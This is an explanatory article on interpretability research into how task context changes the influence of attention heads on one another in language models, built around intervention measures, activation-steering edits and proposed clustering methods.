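Researchers can alter a component of a language model and measure what changes downstream, whereas brain scans can't easily establish whether one region changes another. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, ran this kind of experiment with pairs of prompts that differ only in the question.

Each prompt states whether each of three one-way links, A→B, B→C and A→C, is present, with invented words as names for A, B and C. One question is whether A→B and B→C are both present, which would make a path from A to C. The other is whether the direct link A→C is present. Mohapatra and Bassett used the four combinations of facts for which the two questions have opposite answers.

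In each of five models, the researchers tracked three attention heads that contributed measurably to the answer, labeled H1, H2 and H3 in order of depth. They also tracked one later site, the full list of numbers that the model keeps for the last token, measured at the input to a later layer.

Their first measure is influence, the effect of one site on a later one:

I(i→j) = (z⁺ − z⁻) / 4

They move the output of site i two standard deviations one way, then two the other way. They move it along the direction that best reflects the average difference between the two questions, after removing the part that separates true from false answers. The values z⁺ and z⁻ are the resulting positions of site j along the corresponding direction for that site, also in standard deviations. If they are 0.06 and −0.02, the influence is 0.08/4, or 0.02. Everything between the two sites runs as usual, so influence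 includes indirect effects.

Their second measure is importance, the effect of a site on the answer:

P(i) = m − m(replaced)

Here m is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, and m(replaced) is the value of m when the site's output is replaced with its average over reference prompts. A component can be equally important for two tasks even if it affects different parts of the model in each.

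In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest of the five models, H1's influence changed with the question:

| Influence of H1 on | Path question | Direct-link question |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later site | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

H1's influence on H3 more than doubled and its influence on H2 almost disappeared, although the facts and the weights were the same in both cases.

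### Whether influence changes more than importance

In the other four models, Mohapatra and Bassett compared how much the two measures changed between the questions. The four sites give six influence values, one for each pair, and four importance values. Mohapatra and Bassett treated each list of values as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors for the two questions. The angle is 0 degrees if every value grows by the same factor, and larger if their proportions change. For example, the angle between (3, 1) and (1, 3) is about 53 degrees.

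Influence rotated more than importance in all four models, but by very different amounts. The last two columns leave out the later site.

| Model | Extra rotation of influence, all sites | Rotation of influence, heads only | Rotation of importance, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

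The later site explains much of the contrast in the first column. It combines the contributions of all earlier components, so replacing it does far more damage than replacing one head. Its value makes up at least 97.8% of the squared length of the importance list, so the list can hardly rotate. In Gemma, the later site's importance fell from 8.0 logits to 3.3, but the list rotated by only 4.2 degrees.

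Among the heads alone, influence rotated more than importance in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that influence can change with the question, but little evidence that it generally changes more than importance. Noise alone also produces some rotation, because angles can't be negative. Comparing two halves of the prompts for one question would show how much rotation comes from noise.

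### Switching the task inside the model

The path and direct-link questions differ in both wording and task. To separate the two, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the task inside Gemma and Qwen without changing the text. They numbered the facts and asked either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same about Fact 2. They then computed the average difference between the model's internal states just before layer 12 for the two questions. Adding this difference while the model read a question about Fact 1 should make it answer about Fact 2.

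They computed the difference from prompts on which both questions had the same answer, so it was unlikely to encode only "true" or "false". After the edit, each model switched its answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers, and kept it on all 512 where they required the same one. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

The edit also changed which fact the heads responded to. The table shows the average squared change in a head's output, before and after the edit, when one fact changes from absent to present. The written question is always about Fact 1.

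| Head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The two responses almost exactly swap when the task changes. A researcher who measured only how much each head's output varied would see almost no difference between the tasks, even though the heads now carry information about a different fact.

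This switch extended well beyond the chosen heads. Mohapatra and Bassett scored all 672 heads in Gemma and all 1,600 in Qwen on a scale where 1 means a complete switch to the other fact. In the last third of the layers after the edit, the median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

However, no single head controlled the switch, which seems to depend on many components. Restoring the original output of either H2 or H3, with the edit still in place, reversed less than 2% of the change in the answer's score.

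The edit also moved the influence values closer to those for an ordinary question about Fact 2, reducing the squared distance by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen. It therefore brought the model close to the state that this question normally produces.

### Predicting one head's response from another's

A head may respond to another fact simply because earlier layers now send it different information. To test whether the relation between two heads also changed, Mohapatra and Bassett built a response map, a table of numbers that converts a change in H2's output into a predicted change in H3's. They did this separately for every prompt:

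1. Push H2's output in two directions related to the facts, and record how H3's output changes.
2. Combine the results into one map for the unedited model and another for the edited one.
3. Replace H2's output with its output from a prompt in which one fact is different.
4. Predict the change in H3 with the map for the current condition, then with the average of the two maps, and compare both predictions with the actual change.

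If H2 affected H3 in the same way in both conditions, the two maps would be the same and averaging them would cost nothing. Instead, using the map for the current condition reduced the average squared error by 53.6% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. The errors themselves show how different the models are:

| Prediction | Error in Gemma | Error in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| H3 does not change | 0.041 | 0.124 |
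| Average of the two maps | 0.016 | 0.105 |
| Map for the current condition | 0.007 | 0.100 |

In Gemma, the map for the current condition has about 82% less error than predicting no change. In Qwen it has only 19% less, so a simple map describes the relation between these heads poorly in either condition. This is strong evidence that the relation between one pair of heads changes in Gemma, but weak evidence of such a change in Qwen. The maps also require measurements on the same prompt, so they do not yet predict how the heads will behave on a new one.

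In another experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett kept the question fixed and changed a fact. They fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked the models whether two links were both present. If one link is absent, the other can't affect the answer. They made the same change to H2, targeting one link, whether or not the other link was present. When the targeted link could affect the answer, H3's average squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. After they subtracted the effect of scrambled changes to H2, the increase held for both links in Qwen but only one in Gemma.

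These are simple tasks with one-word answers, and the influence measurements cover three heads and one later site out of the hundreds of components in each model. Questions about neighbouring facts may also use far more of the same components than translation and arithmetic do. Han and colleagues found that tasks in different domains share few of their most influential neurons. It is still unknown how often larger groups of components change their effects on one another in ordinary use.

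### What a clustering study would have to measure

To detect such changes, researchers would have to cluster the activations from each task separately and compare the results with those from pooled prompts. For example, four hypothetical neurons, A, B, C and D, could have the same averages and variances in two tasks but different correlations. In task 1, A varies with B, and C varies with D. In task 2, A varies with C, and B varies with D. All other correlations are zero.

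| Pairs | Task 1 | Task 2 | Pooled, even mix | Pooled, 80% task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| A–C and B–D | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

If the prompts are split evenly between the two tasks, the two ways of pairing the neurons are tied, so the algorithm may return either. If 80% of the prompts come from task 1, it will reliably return task 1's pairs, and the modules will look stable even though the neurons pair differently in task 2. A separate co-activation graph for each task would show both pairings.

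Two graphs from different tasks will always differ somewhat because of sampling noise. Researchers can estimate this noise as Salehi and colleagues did, by splitting each task's prompts in half and comparing the graphs from the two halves. If link strengths correlate at 0.9 between the two code graphs but at 0.6 between a code graph and a mathematics graph, the extra difference is evidence of a change between tasks. If both correlations are 0.6, the difference between tasks may be noise. Researchers should compare the links as well as the groups, since a slight change in the links can move many neurons from one group to another.

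Researchers could give the model the same articles with different instructions, such as to summarise them or to list the people they mention, and record activations only after the instruction. This would keep differences in the text out of the comparison.

Even separate graphs contain only correlations, which can change because two neurons receive a new shared input. Measuring influence between groups requires an intervention. Researchers could amplify one cluster by a fixed amount, measure the change in every other cluster, and repeat this for each cluster and task. Ten clusters would give 90 influence values per task, compared with hundreds of billions for all pairs of neurons in a 7B model. Matched random groups would again provide the baseline.
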